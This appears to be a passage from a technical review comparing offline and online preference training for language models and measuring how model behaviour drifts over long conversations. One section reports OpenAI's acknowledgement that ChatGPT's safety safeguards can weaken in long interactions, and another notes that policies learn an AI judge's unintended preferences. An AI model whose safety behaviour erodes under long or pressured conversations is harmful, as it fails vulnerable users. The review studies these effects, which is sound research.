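Researchers have begun to apply DAgger's approach to language models that carry out long tasks. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) notes that covariate shift in these tasks can affect the whole history, including the model's own earlier actions. In its method, the learner starts a software task and an expert model takes over partway and finishes it, showing how to continue from a history the learner created. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), a teacher model labels new attempts by smaller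 models at real programming problems. Software tasks suit these methods because automatic tests can check the result and no user has to answer at every turn.

### Why the theorem does not settle the matter for DPO

The bounds describe the worst case for a learner that copies an expert, where each action is either the expert's or a mistake. DPO instead compares two replies, and many other replies to the same history may be just as good. Developers can also infer little about ε from a low DPO loss, because a policy can rank the two replies correctly and still be unlikely to write a good one. Sun applies the T²ε and Tε bounds to language models to explain why RLHF can beat plain imitation, but his argument covers only a single reply.

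Growth with the square of the length is not inevitable in imitation either. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that a learner can reach growth in proportion to length from recordings alone, under these conditions:

- Training uses the logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the expert's action.
- The expert always acts the same way in the same situation.
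- The learner uses the same parameters at every step.
- The learner is capable, in principle, of representing the expert's behaviour exactly.

They also showed that, without further assumptions about the class of policies, consulting the expert online cannot improve on this. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the learner's disadvantage once they put the rewards on a common scale. Length also made little difference for text generation, although those results were less clear.

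Language models use the same parameters at every turn, and developers routinely train them with logarithmic losses. But most messages have many good answers, so a person or model writing replies will rarely behave like the fixed expert in the theorem. For experts whose actions vary, Foster and colleagues found that growth with the square of the length can be unavoidable unless a condition similar to easy recovery holds. The theorem also assumes recordings of the expert's complete runs, whereas first-problematic-reply data ends at the first correction.

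### When users respond to a different model

A preference pair can become outdated even if its label was right. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* notes that a user's follow-up message may indicate that a reply was wrong or ignored an instruction. If training removes such mistakes, users should send fewer of these messages and will send other kinds instead.

Training made Moshi speak up more often and at greater length. A user who might have had to ask the old version "Are you there?" after a long silence might now have to interrupt a long answer. The old label is still correct, because answering "Are you there?" is still better than saying nothing, but the situation arises less often. The dataset may contain few examples of a user trying to cut Moshi short.

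This is a form of covariate shift. Developers cannot fix it by rewriting the assistant's side of an old transcript, because the user's recorded words would still be replies to the old model. People may also change their habits over weeks, for example by asking harder questions once they trust an assistant.

The idea is plausible, but the Moshi study doesn't test it. Wu and colleagues had transcripts of conversations with both versions. Comparing what users said to each could have been informative, but the published results compare the ratings instead.

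### Reasons to expect early lessons to last

A model uses the same parameters at turn 3 and turn 13. If it learns to admit that it does not know a date, it uses those parameters whenever a user asks for one. In Foster and colleagues' theory, for an expert that always acts the same way, the bound grows in proportion to length if the learner uses the same parameters throughout, but with the square of the length if it has separate ones for each step.

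The Moshi ratings give some support for this, since the gain in engagement was still present in conversations of about two minutes. But training on early replies might have failed to improve coherence for some other reason.

Preventing the first mistake may also prevent later ones. Suppose each reply has a 0.1 probability of being bad until the first bad reply, and a 0.3 probability after it. A 20-reply conversation then has 4.2 bad replies on average. If training on first bad replies halves the lower rate to 0.05 and leaves the higher one at 0.3, the average falls to 2.8. The number of bad replies after the first one drops by more than a third, even though the model has learned nothing about recovery. Halving the higher rate instead would bring the average down to 2.6, so in this example avoiding the first mistake is almost as useful as learning to recover from it.

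The experiment by Sinha and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since models were more accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers had been correct. The more an error raises the chance of later errors, the more there is to gain from preventing the first one. Compounding error is therefore a reason to train on first mistakes and on later replies too.

Some errors also do little lasting damage. A user who hears a wrong date can object, and the assistant can correct it in the next reply, so u in the DAgger bound is small. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* reports that a model can often revise its behaviour after reading the user's follow-up. Nam and colleagues deliberately left out such feedback, so their results may overstate the problem for users who notice mistakes and complain. Reliability also depends on the task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*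 (2026) found that models could keep a simple counter, adding one at each turn, whereas models had failed to keep the running sum that Sinha and colleagues tested.

Models do not always recover from a mistake when users supply more information. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which models misjudged what the user wanted and stuck to the mistake as new details arrived. The evidence on whether reasoning before answering helps is mixed. Sinha and colleagues found that it removed the effect of earlier errors, but Nam and colleagues list Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models that did worse, even though they allowed it to reason first. Moshi has little opportunity to reason first because it has to answer in real time.

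### What each explanation predicts

More than one of these explanations may be true, and all but the last are consistent with a model whose advantage shrinks in long conversations. They differ in when the advantage should shrink and what should restore it.

| Explanation | Expected pattern | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The trained model improves after clean histories, even long ones, but much less after its own mistakes | Pairs from later in the conversation, or planted mistakes, even if the dataset then stays fixed |
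| Covariate shift | Gains shrink as the policy's own turns become less like those in the data, and mistakes that are hard to repair lead to more mistakes | Histories written by the latest policy, more than new replies to old histories |
| Changed users | On the same topics, people say different things to the old and new models, and gains are smaller with live users than with recorded messages | New conversations with real users, or with simulated users who respond as real ones would |
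| Early lessons last | Gains remain at late turns, including after mistakes | Nothing further, and later pairs add little |

Comparing early and late turns cannot separate the effect of selecting the first bad reply from the effect of length, because late turns usually follow histories that are longer and contain more mistakes. Researchers would need to compare replies at the same turn with a clean history and with a flawed one, before and after training. If training helped equally with both histories, the lack of recovery examples would be an unlikely cause of the mixed Moshi ratings.

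## How much do current models change over a long conversation?

The Moshi ratings came from spoken conversations of about two minutes. Researchers have studied text models more closely, and the amount of change depends on what they measured. Models solve far fewer tasks when a user supplies the details over several messages, but this drop already appears by the second turn. Models can follow instructions from the start of a conversation less closely as it continues, and the values they express can shift within a few turns. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

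Only some of these changes count as drift, which is a change between early and late turns of the same conversation. The experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, so the effects may be larger or smaller in newer models.

### Task performance

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 instructions that a model could normally answer in one reply and split each into several short messages. The tasks included writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems. In one problem, the model has to work out how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but two melt every 15 minutes. A simulated user first asks when Jay will be ready and then reveals at most one more fact per turn. A model that answers before it hears about the melting may say three hours instead of the correct five.

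The researchers ran each instruction ten times on each of 15 models. Scores averaged 39% lower when the instruction came in pieces than when it came all at once. GPT-4.1's score fell from 96.6 to 72.6 on code and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. The rewording explains little of the drop, because models that received all the pieces in a single message kept about 95% of their original score.

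Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Splitting the instruction lowered a model's 90th-percentile score by 16%, but it more than doubled the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, to about 50 points. When the randomness of text generation was set to zero for both GPT-4o and the simulated user, the gap was still about 30 points, compared with 3 points for whole instructions.

This effect is large, but length is not its main cause. In a further experiment, Laban and Hayashi split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less reliable with only two pieces, and splitting the instructions further made little difference. In a translation task, where each turn added two sentences to the text, the models did about as well as when they received the whole document at once. Adding a sentence rarely changes the right translation of the earlier ones, whereas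 the melting snowballs change the whole answer to Jay's problem.

The researchers found that models often guessed missing details, answered too early and then relied on their own wrong answers, which is a form of compounding error. The first guess may come in the first reply, so a model may already be relying on a wrong answer by turn two.

The simulated conversations were simpler than real ones. The user always supplied every necessary fact and never gave up or changed the subject, and a conversation ended successfully as soon as the model gave a correct answer. Laban and Hayashi therefore think they probably underestimated the problem.

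### Obedience to earlier instructions

*Drift No More* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models keep to instructions that a user later contradicts. The models had to rewrite a passage over eight turns, always as three bullet points of 100 to 200 words in total and in a formal academic tone. The user then asked for a more conversational style, a personal anecdote and other changes that increasingly conflicted with these rules.

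In one published example with a limit of 130 words, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 118 words on the first turn, 170 on the second and 160 on the third. After a reminder of the rules, it wrote 125.

The main measurement was more abstract. At each turn, the researchers compared the probabilities that the tested model and GPT-4.1 gave to possible next tokens after the same history:

D_t = KL(q_t ‖ p_t)

Here q_t is the tested model's probability distribution at turn t, and p_t is GPT-4.1's. KL is the same divergence as in the RLHF penalty, and D_t is zero if the two distributions are identical. GPT-4.1 also received the original goal and served as a stand-in for a model that keeps to it.

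The divergence went up and down but did not rise steadily. It averaged about 17.5 for Llama 3.1 8B and 15.0 for the 70B version. Dongre and colleagues describe this as an equilibrium and propose a simple model of it:

D_(t+1) = D_t + g(D_t) + η_t − δ_t

The term g(D_t) is a systematic increase or decrease in the divergence, η_t is random variation, and δ_t is the effect of a reminder. If g is negative when the divergence is high and positive when it is low, the divergence returns to a stable level.

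To look for such a pull, the researchers fitted a straight line that uses the current divergence to predict how much it will change. The slope was negative for every model, as their theory predicts, but random variation alone would also produce a negative slope. Suppose the divergence at each turn is an independent draw from a distribution with a mean of 15. A value of 20 will fall by 5 on average, and a value of 12 will rise by 3, which gives a slope of −1 although nothing is pulling the model back. The fitted slopes for Llama 3.1 70B were −1.05 without reminders and −1.01 with them.

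A slow rise could also go unnoticed. If the divergence grew by 0.5 per turn, with random variation that had a standard deviation of 4, the expected slope over eight turns would still be about −0.94. With reminders, the slope for Llama 3.1 8B was −2.44, which in the researchers' model would make the swings grow instead of settle. The experiment therefore shows no sign of runaway drift over eight turns, but it is weak evidence for a stable equilibrium.

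The comparison with GPT-4.1 could also hide a change that is clear to the user, because D_t could stay level if both models became less formal at the same rate.

The study's second setting was τ-Bench, a set of simulated conversations in which customers shop or book flights. The models under test played the customer, so the results describe simulated users, not assistants. Average divergence ranged from 5.8 to 6.9 and stayed fairly level across turns. This matters to developers who train dialogue models with simulated users, because a model would learn from misleading conversations if the simulated customer drifted from its goal.

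In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) tracked the effect of an instruction over a much longer conversation. In the first turn, they told a model to answer as a person who strongly valued the welfare of people close to them, or as one who strongly rejected it. The model then answered 100 questions in a random order without being reminded of the instruction. They ran each version 50 times with Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B.

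A judge model scored each answer on a scale from −10 to 10 by ranking it against texts with known scores. Both instructions gradually lost influence, and the answers moved towards neutral. The instruction to reject other people's welfare lost influence slightly faster. Both models could follow instructions of this kind at first, since they had responded well to them in single replies.

The fading may not have been a mistake, since a person who asks a model to play a role for one question may not want it to play that role for the next 99. Kim and colleagues also don't report a 100-turn run without the instruction, which would have shown how much the questions and the growing history alone changed the answers.

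### Expressed values

A model's values can shift even when nobody has asked it to adopt any. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, studied two conflicts: personal freedom against security, and concern for everyone's welfare against personal power. They wrote ten scenarios, and a simulated user discussed each one with three open models (Qwen3 14B and two versions of Llama 3.1) for ten turns. The researchers steered only the user towards one side in some conditions, and both the user and the assistant in others.

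To measure the assistant's values, they trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates from a model's internal activity how strongly a text expresses each value. At every turn, they subtracted the standardized score for one value from the score for its opposite. The net drift is the change in this difference from turn 1 to turn 10.

When neither side had instructions to favour a value, the net drift was:

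| Model | Towards general welfare, away from power | Towards freedom, away from security |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | +0.97 | −0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.51 | +0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.01 | +0.50 |

One unit is one standard deviation of the probe's scores on its training texts. The sign and size both vary, so no single tendency describes all three models.

In most scenarios, the assistant moved towards the side that the simulated user favoured. When the researchers steered the user and the assistant in opposite directions, the side that the model leaned towards before steering usually won (39 of 48 cases, judged by the average over all ten turns).

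That average can hide a rapid change. When a system prompt told Qwen3 to favour freedom and the user argued for security, the score started at 2.10, dropped to between 0.1 and 0.4 on the second turn and stayed there. Given the same instruction and the same kind of pressure, Llama 3.1 70B declined more steadily, from 1.13 to 0.40, while the 8B version stayed between 0.55 and 0.83.

Part of the early change may come from differences between the messages. The first user message was fixed and introduced the dilemma, so it may have prompted a stronger statement of values than the follow-up questions did. The probe is only moderately accurate. The researchers trained it on separate annotated texts and did not check its scores for these conversations against human judgements.

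### Safety behaviour

The evidence on safety comes mainly from OpenAI and is less detailed. OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* on 26 August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute mental-health crises and a lawsuit from a California couple alleging that ChatGPT had assisted in their 16-year-old son's suicide. The next day, a spokesperson said that safeguards such as referrals to crisis helplines work best in short exchanges and "can sometimes become less reliable in long interactions", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. The spokesperson added that some of what the model learned in safety training may weaken.

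Since the model's parameters don't change during a conversation, the OpenAI spokesperson presumably meant that the model gives less safe replies after a long history. The statement matters because OpenAI can observe far more long conversations than outside researchers, and it had little to gain from admitting the problem. But the spokesperson gave no rate and didn't say at what length the decline begins.

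A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced a plan to pass sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Reasoning models' performance fell about as much as other models' on the tasks that Laban and Hayashi split into pieces, but the researchers did not test responses to distress.

OpenAI later reported that an updated version of GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder. This figure could apply to single replies or to whole conversations. If each reply had a 95% chance of being acceptable, independently of the others, only 36% of 20-turn conversations would be free of unacceptable replies, compared with 95% if the figure applied to whole conversations. Measuring drift also requires the same model's score in short conversations or at early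 turns.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates that help ChatGPT with a related problem, noticing risk that emerges over time through subtle or changing cues. A model could miss this kind of risk without becoming any less careful, if no single message looked alarming and it did not connect them. A test of safety in long conversations therefore needs to include both clear warning signs that come late and signs that only add up across many turns.

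### Do reminders help?

Repeating earlier information is the simplest remedy, because it requires no training. Laban and Hayashi tried two versions on four of their tasks. In one, every user message repeated all the facts given so far. In the other, the user repeated everything in one extra message at the end.

| Model | Facts given one at a time | Facts repeated at every turn | Facts repeated at the end | Whole instruction at once |
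|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 | 86.8 |
| GPT-4o | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 | 93.0 |

Repeating the facts at every turn recovered 31% of GPT-4o mini's loss and 18% of GPT-4o's. The summary at the end recovered roughly half for both models, but in practice nobody knows which message will be the last. Much of the loss remained with both methods even though the model had just seen every fact again, so forgetting cannot be the whole explanation. The model's earlier wrong answers were still in the conversation. Laban and Hayashi therefore advise users to collect their requirements and start a new chat.

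In the τ-Bench conversations, Dongre and colleagues restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. This lowered average divergence from GPT-4.1 by only 6% to 12%, but another language model, acting as judge, gave clearly higher marks on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Model playing the customer | Divergence, before → after | Judge's score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 → 5.39 | 2.84 → 3.30 |
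| Qwen2 7B | 6.82 → 6.38 | 2.86 → 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 → 6.07 | 2.69 → 3.42 |

The judge partly scored how well each message served the goal, which the reminder had just repeated. The paper also contains conflicting results. Another of its summaries gives much larger reductions in divergence (about 30% for Llama 3.1 8B) and baseline judge scores above 4. In the fitted results, reminders lowered the estimated equilibrium for Llama 3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6 but raised it for the 70B version from 14.8 to 15.7. It is plausible that reminders help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

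Liscio and colleagues used a more selective method, in which a judge model checked each reply and added a corrective instruction when the assistant was moving away from its assigned value. This worked no better than a single fixed instruction at the start in the conflict between freedom and security, but it helped in some of the other conversations. For example, Llama 3.1 8B kept favouring power throughout, whereas with the fixed instruction it had returned to favouring general welfare by turn 7.

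The intended values often held better with steering, which changes the model's internal activity directly while it writes, but steering in some directions made the text collapse into repetition. In the worst case, Qwen3's coherence score was 21.5 out of 100, compared with 83.5 without steering.

### Does drift keep growing?

Yao (2026) argues in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* that a model's guesses about a user remain in the conversation and shape its later guesses, so the current message gradually loses influence. The argument is theoretical, and Yao does not measure the effect. Dongre and colleagues argue from their eight-turn experiment and the τ-Bench conversations that drift does not build up without limit.

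The experiments contradict each other less than these positions do, because they used conversations of different lengths, measured different things and had users who behaved differently.

| Experiment | Turns | Measure | Does the user push? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and Hayashi, pieces of a task | 2–8 | Success at the task | No | A drop at two turns, with little change afterwards |
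| Dongre and colleagues, rewriting | 8 | Divergence from GPT-4.1 | Yes, more strongly over time | Ups and downs without a clear rise |
| Liscio and colleagues | 10 | Balance between two values | In some conditions | Early drops, slow shifts or stability, depending on the model |
| Kim and colleagues | 100 | Strength of an assigned value | No | A gradual return towards neutral |

A slow decline can look like stability in a short test. Suppose an instruction shifts a model's answers by 6 points at first, and each turn reduces the remaining shift by 2%. After eight turns the shift is still 5.1 points, and normal variation between replies could hide the difference. After 100 turns it is 0.8 points, and the decline has levelled off because so little of the shift remains. The numbers are invented, but they show how fading over 100 turns and apparent stability over eight could both be true.

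Levelling off is therefore not always good. A model may settle where it still follows the user's instruction fairly well, or where the instruction has no effect. A curve that plots only distance from another model does not show which of these has happened.

User pressure also complicates the comparison. In the rewriting task, the system prompt made the rules mandatory on every turn, so it was reasonable to count obeying a conflicting later request as drift. But in an ordinary conversation, a user who asks for a formal style and later for an informal one has usually changed their mind. Researchers need to decide which earlier instructions still apply before they can tell a failure from a correct response to new information.

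The evidence suggests that drift in these models is uneven and often small over about ten turns, except where behaviour changes suddenly in the first or second reply. Over 100 turns, an instruction that nobody repeats can lose much of its influence. These experiments do not establish whether drift continues over hundreds of turns with real users, who return to old topics and react to what the model has said.

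### Drift and the effect of training

These researchers all tested finished models, and none compared offline with online training, so their results do not by themselves show that offline training data causes drift. A model might change because early instructions lose influence as the conversation grows, because it builds on its own earlier mistakes, or because the user keeps asking for something else. Any of these could happen after either kind of training.

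One result suggests that online training is not enough on its own. DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning on its own attempts, yet its scores in Laban and Hayashi's experiment fell by 39%, the same as the average for all 15 models. Online training on whole conversations, which is different, might still help.

The Moshi study's mixed ratings measured a trained model's advantage over its earlier version, whereas drift is change within one model. Suppose training raises a model's score from 60 to 65 at the start of a conversation, and both versions lose 20 points by the end. The trained model drifts badly but keeps its five-point advantage. If only the trained version declines, the advantage disappears. To attribute that loss to the training data, researchers would have to train copies of one model on different data and compare them at the same early and late turns.

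## Does online training beat offline training on single replies?

Researchers have compared offline and online training far more often on single replies than on whole conversations. In the single-reply experiments, the history stays fixed, usually as one prompt, and the two methods differ only in whether they train on old or fresh replies. Online training has generally done better, but the gap ranges from nothing to more than 20 percentage points, depending on the task and on who wrote the offline replies. Renewing the data every few updates closes most of the gap.

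Online training's advantage needs explaining because most online RLHF relies on a reward model trained on the same human choices that an offline method can use directly. In a computer game, by contrast, a learner that plays another round gets real points from the game.

### Five explanations put to the test

In 2024, Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran an experiment that let them check a policy against a known standard. They trained a preference model with 11 billion parameters, treated its labels as the truth, and used it to relabel four public datasets. These covered summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness, and replies from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The offline policy learned directly from the relabelled pairs. For online training, a smaller preference model learned from the same pairs and then labelled the policy's new replies.

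Most of the policies had 770 million parameters. Online and offline training both used IPO, a method related to DPO that pushes the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed value instead of widening it without limit.

The researchers compared online and offline policies that had moved equally far from the starting model, measured by KL divergence. For both, the win rate rose with this distance and then fell. At the same distance, online policies generally won more often, and the best online policies beat the best offline ones on all four datasets. Online training did better even though the researchers tuned the offline method more, trying several learning rates, penalties and training lengths for it but only one fixed configuration online.

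They then tested five possible reasons for the gap.

**Online training covers a wider range of replies.** The researchers saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and trained an offline policy on the result. Training on the pairs in their original order would have repeated the online run, because the same starting model would have made the same updates. The shuffled pairs gave little improvement over the ordinary offline data, except on Chatbot Arena, where the policy came much closer to the online result. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. It therefore seems to matter that the policy trains on each pair at about the time when it would write such replies itself.

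**Closeness to what the model already writes mattered more than reply quality.** Offline training improved the starting model only slightly when the final online policy, which had a high win rate, wrote both replies in each pair. It worked better when the starting model had written at least one of the two. In one such dataset, the other reply came from an online policy after 800 of its 4,000 updates, and the results were about as good as with the ordinary data. Wu and colleagues' pairs for Moshi also mixed the model's own replies with another model's.

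**Offline policies are less accurate judges than preference models.** The preference models used for online training agreed with the standard on about 70–90% of their training pairs, while offline policies used as judges peaked at about 70%. This difference does not explain the gap between online and offline training, because policies that judged more accurately did not write better replies.

To test whether the gap between online and offline training comes from losses that compare two replies, Tang and colleagues tried a simpler loss that only raises the probability of the winning reply. The gap remained on two of the three datasets they show. But with this loss, training on the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so how much the order of the data matters depends on the loss.

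The gap between ordinary offline and online training narrowed only slowly as the policies grew to 11 billion parameters. Models of that size are small by current standards, and it is unclear from the study whether the gap would close in larger ones.

### Better classifiers and worse writers

A policy can also serve as a classifier that picks whichever of two replies has gained more log-probability since the start of training. Offline policies picked the preferred reply in roughly 60–70% of the pairs in the dataset. Online policies did so about half the time or slightly less, yet they wrote better replies. Among the offline runs, classification accuracy had little connection with win rate.

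This is possible because the loss depends only on the gap between the two replies, which also widens when both lose probability and the rejected one loses more. Tang and colleagues found that the preferred replies in the dataset lost probability in every kind of training, and most of all offline. This does not necessarily mean that training has failed, since the policy may be moving towards replies that are better than either of the two.

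### Coverage: where the missing probability goes

Suppose a prompt has only three possible replies, A, B and C. The dataset contains one judgement, that A is better than B. The table shows the reference model and two policies that training could produce, with β set to 1.

| | Reference model | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.400 | 0.686 | 0.300 |
| Probability of B | 0.400 | 0.114 | 0.050 |
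| Probability of C | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.650 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| KL divergence from reference | 0 | 0.23 | 0.58 |

For policy Q, the ratios to the reference model are 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 for A and 0.05/0.4 = 0.125 for B. The first is six times the second, so the loss is −ln σ(ln 6) = −ln(6/7), or about 0.15. Policy P also makes A six times as likely as B and has the same loss. But Q gives most of its probability to C, which nobody has judged, and the loss is the same whether C is excellent, rude or false.

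An online method would soon sample C. If it sampled two replies per prompt, C would appear in 36% of pairs at the start, and in 88% once its probability reached 0.65. A judge who disliked C could mark it down long before then.

A learned reward model may still score C wrongly. If it scores A at 1.79, B at 0 and C at −1, the policy that best balances these scores against the KL penalty has probabilities of about 0.84, 0.14 and 0.03. If it mistakenly scores C at 3, C's probability rises to 0.59. Online training thus fills in the missing information about C with the reward model's estimate, so it helps only as far as that estimate is accurate.

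Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a theorem about coverage in *The Importance of Online Data*. They measured coverage by the largest possible value of π/π₀, where π is the probability that a trained policy gives a reply and π₀ is the probability that the reference model gives the same reply. In the toy case the ratio cannot exceed 5, because the probability of C can rise from 0.2 to at most 1. The ratio can reach a billion if the reference model gives a reply a probability of one in a billion.

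The theorem assumes that the learned reward has a mean squared error of ε on replies from the reference model. The policy's shortfall from the best possible one is then at most proportional to C√ε, where C is the coverage ratio. For DPO, this ratio has to be limited for every possible policy, a condition called global coverage. For online RLHF, it only has to be limited for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. If all scores lie between −R and R, online RLHF stays within a divergence of 2R/β.

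With ε = 0.01 and a ratio of 5, C√ε is 0.5. With a ratio of a billion, it is 100 million, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. The limit for online training is never larger than the one for DPO, but it can still be very large, so the theorem does not guarantee that online training will work well.

Song and colleagues also proved that DPO can fail completely without global coverage. In their example, the reference model gives one of three replies a probability of exactly zero. A policy that is nearly right about the other two still gives that reply some probability, which makes its KL divergence from the reference model infinite. Language models normally give every reply at least a tiny probability, so real failures should be less drastic.

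The shuffled-data experiment is compatible with the coverage argument. The offline policy was trained on every reply that the online policy had written and still did worse, but training on those pairs in a different order can move a policy towards replies that the online policy never wrote and nobody judged. The experiment shows that a wide range of data is not enough, though gaps in the data may still do harm.

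### Fresh replies without fresh labels

The toy case also suggests a remedy that needs no judge. Policies P and Q have the same DPO loss but different KL divergences from the reference model, and measuring the divergence requires only samples from the policy. Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, uses this difference. It trains with DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs and uses unlabelled replies sampled from the current policy to penalize movement away from the reference model.

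On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5%, compared with 44.4% for DPO, and a KL divergence from the reference model of 49, compared with 69. With a model half that size, HyPO's win rate was 46.4% and DPO's was 42.2%. HyPO still scored below earlier results for PPO, which, unlike HyPO, also uses a score for every new reply. Keeping the policy near the reference model therefore seems to account for part of online training's advantage.

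The researchers also trained Llama 3 8B, a chat model, and tested it on MT-Bench's two-turn dialogues.

| Model | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 8.31 | 7.89 |
| DPO | 8.08 | 7.41 |
| HyPO | 8.43 | 7.75 |

HyPO slightly improved the first reply but worsened the second. DPO worsened both, the second by about twice as much. The differences are small, the paper gives no margins of error, and the researchers trained only the last four layers of the network. Still, the scores are a reason not to assume that a gain on first replies will carry over to the next turn.

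### Why would a reward model help?

Coverage may not be the whole explanation. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) begins by proving that online and offline training should produce equally good policies under ideal conditions, where the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of preferences and training finds the exact optimum. The result holds however little of the range of replies the data covers. A reward model can lose information from the human choices but cannot add any, so using one seems to be an unnecessary step.

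The researchers then tested the prediction on summaries of online posts. They used DPO in both arms, with the same settings and number of updates, so that only the data differed. They trained the offline arm on human comparisons of summaries by various models. For the second arm, they trained a reward model on those comparisons, generated 25 summaries of each post with the starting policy, and used the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring summaries as a preference pair. When GPT-4o judged the results, the second arm's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed roughly the same when they used only a fraction of the data.

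Nearly tripling the number of posts for the new summaries barely helped, so the gain did not come from the amount of training text. Applying the procedure to a policy already trained with offline DPO improved it further, without new human labels.

Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, a difference they call a generation–verification gap. A reward model can learn the simpler skill from limited data. The second stage then searches only the policies that would be best under some simple reward, instead of all policies that fit the data.

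If this idea is right, online training should lose its advantage when writing is as easy as judging. In one test, the policy wrote two-word summaries, and the advantage shrank to about one point at most. In another, the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a particular human-written summary reappears in the same order. Anyone who can calculate that score already has the ideal answer to copy, and online training brought no improvement in this test.

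This is good evidence for the explanation on one task with fairly small models. It also suggests that offline training should be enough in some cases, such as when replies are very short.

The 10 to 12 point gap reflects a single round of new data rather than continuous online training, because the starting policy wrote all 25 summaries before the updates began. Offline DPO did about as well as that first round when the researchers trained it on the starting policy's own summaries, labelled by GPT-4o. A later round, with summaries from the improved policy, still helped. The source of the summaries therefore explains a good part of the gap, and collecting new ones from the improved policy explains some of the rest.

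### Online feedback from a language model

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested OAIF, in which a general language model, rather than a reward model, judges each new pair of replies. At each step, the current policy writes two replies to a prompt. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, reads them in both orders to cancel out any preference for the reply that comes first, and the average of its two verdicts decides the winner. The policy is then updated once with DPO or a similar loss before it writes the next pair.

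People compared the resulting policies with offline ones.

| Loss and task | Online better | Tie | Offline better |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| DPO, helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| DPO, harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |
| IPO, summaries | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| SLiC, summaries | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% |

SLiC is a loss that stops pushing two replies apart once the preferred one leads by a set margin. Online training beat offline training with all three losses. People judged the replies, so the result is stronger evidence of usefulness than a score from another model would be.

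This result is weaker evidence about the effect of fresh replies alone, because the two arms also differed in the source of their preference labels. The offline policies learned from human choices between older replies, while the online policies learned from PaLM 2-L's choices between their own replies. PaLM 2-L was much larger than the policy, and its labels could contain knowledge that the human labels lacked. A fairer offline baseline would have used PaLM 2-L to relabel the older replies.

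Guo and colleagues also found that the offline policy overfit on the summaries. Its win rate against the starting model dropped sharply after about 3,500 updates, while the online policy's was still rising. They used the best version of each policy for the human comparison, so overlong offline training alone does not explain the results in the table.

An AI judge is also easy to redirect. When the researchers told it to prefer shorter replies, the policy's average reply length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, and its replies were still better than the starting model's. This is also a risk, because a policy will learn a judge's unintended preferences just as readily.

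### The case for offline training

Offline training is cheaper, and the experiments above suggest that developers can improve it without generating text during training. They can have the starting model write the replies, choose pairs close to its normal behaviour, and stop training before the policy overfits.

Online training also has stability problems. Lanchantin and colleagues found that training on mathematics made the policy's next-word choices much less varied, and in some runs the replies became drastically shorter. With chat prompts the replies grew longer, because the reward model gave longer replies higher scores. Training only on chat also damaged other skills, with accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, falling from 47.4% to 35.0%. Mixing mathematics and chat in one online run prevented this, raising MATH500 accuracy to 57.3% and chat scores above their level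 before training. Some of the problems came from DPO itself, which often became unstable in their experiments.

Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking*, tried to get the benefit of fresh data from old replies. They assumed that training mostly changes how a model ranks its likely replies and hardly changes the range of replies it writes. If so, developers can keep the old replies and update only their ranking.

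The method has four steps:

1. The policy writes several replies to each safety prompt.
2. A small reward model ranks them and forms preference pairs. It consists of simple classifiers that read the policy's internal activity, so it needs no large network of its own.
3. During training, the reward model calculates for each pair its confidence γ that the preferred reply really is the safer one.
4. The policy trains on both possible orders, with weights γ and 1 − γ, and the reward model also updates after each batch.

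If γ is 0.8, training on the pair stops changing the policy once the policy's implied confidence reaches 0.8, whereas ordinary DPO would keep widening the gap between the two replies. The table shows the average share of replies that two safety classifiers marked as unsafe on three sets of prompts.

| Model | Offline DPO | Re-ranking | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.7% | 21.4% | 17.1% |
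| Llama 2 13B | 25.7% | 24.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.8% | 7.2% | 4.8% |

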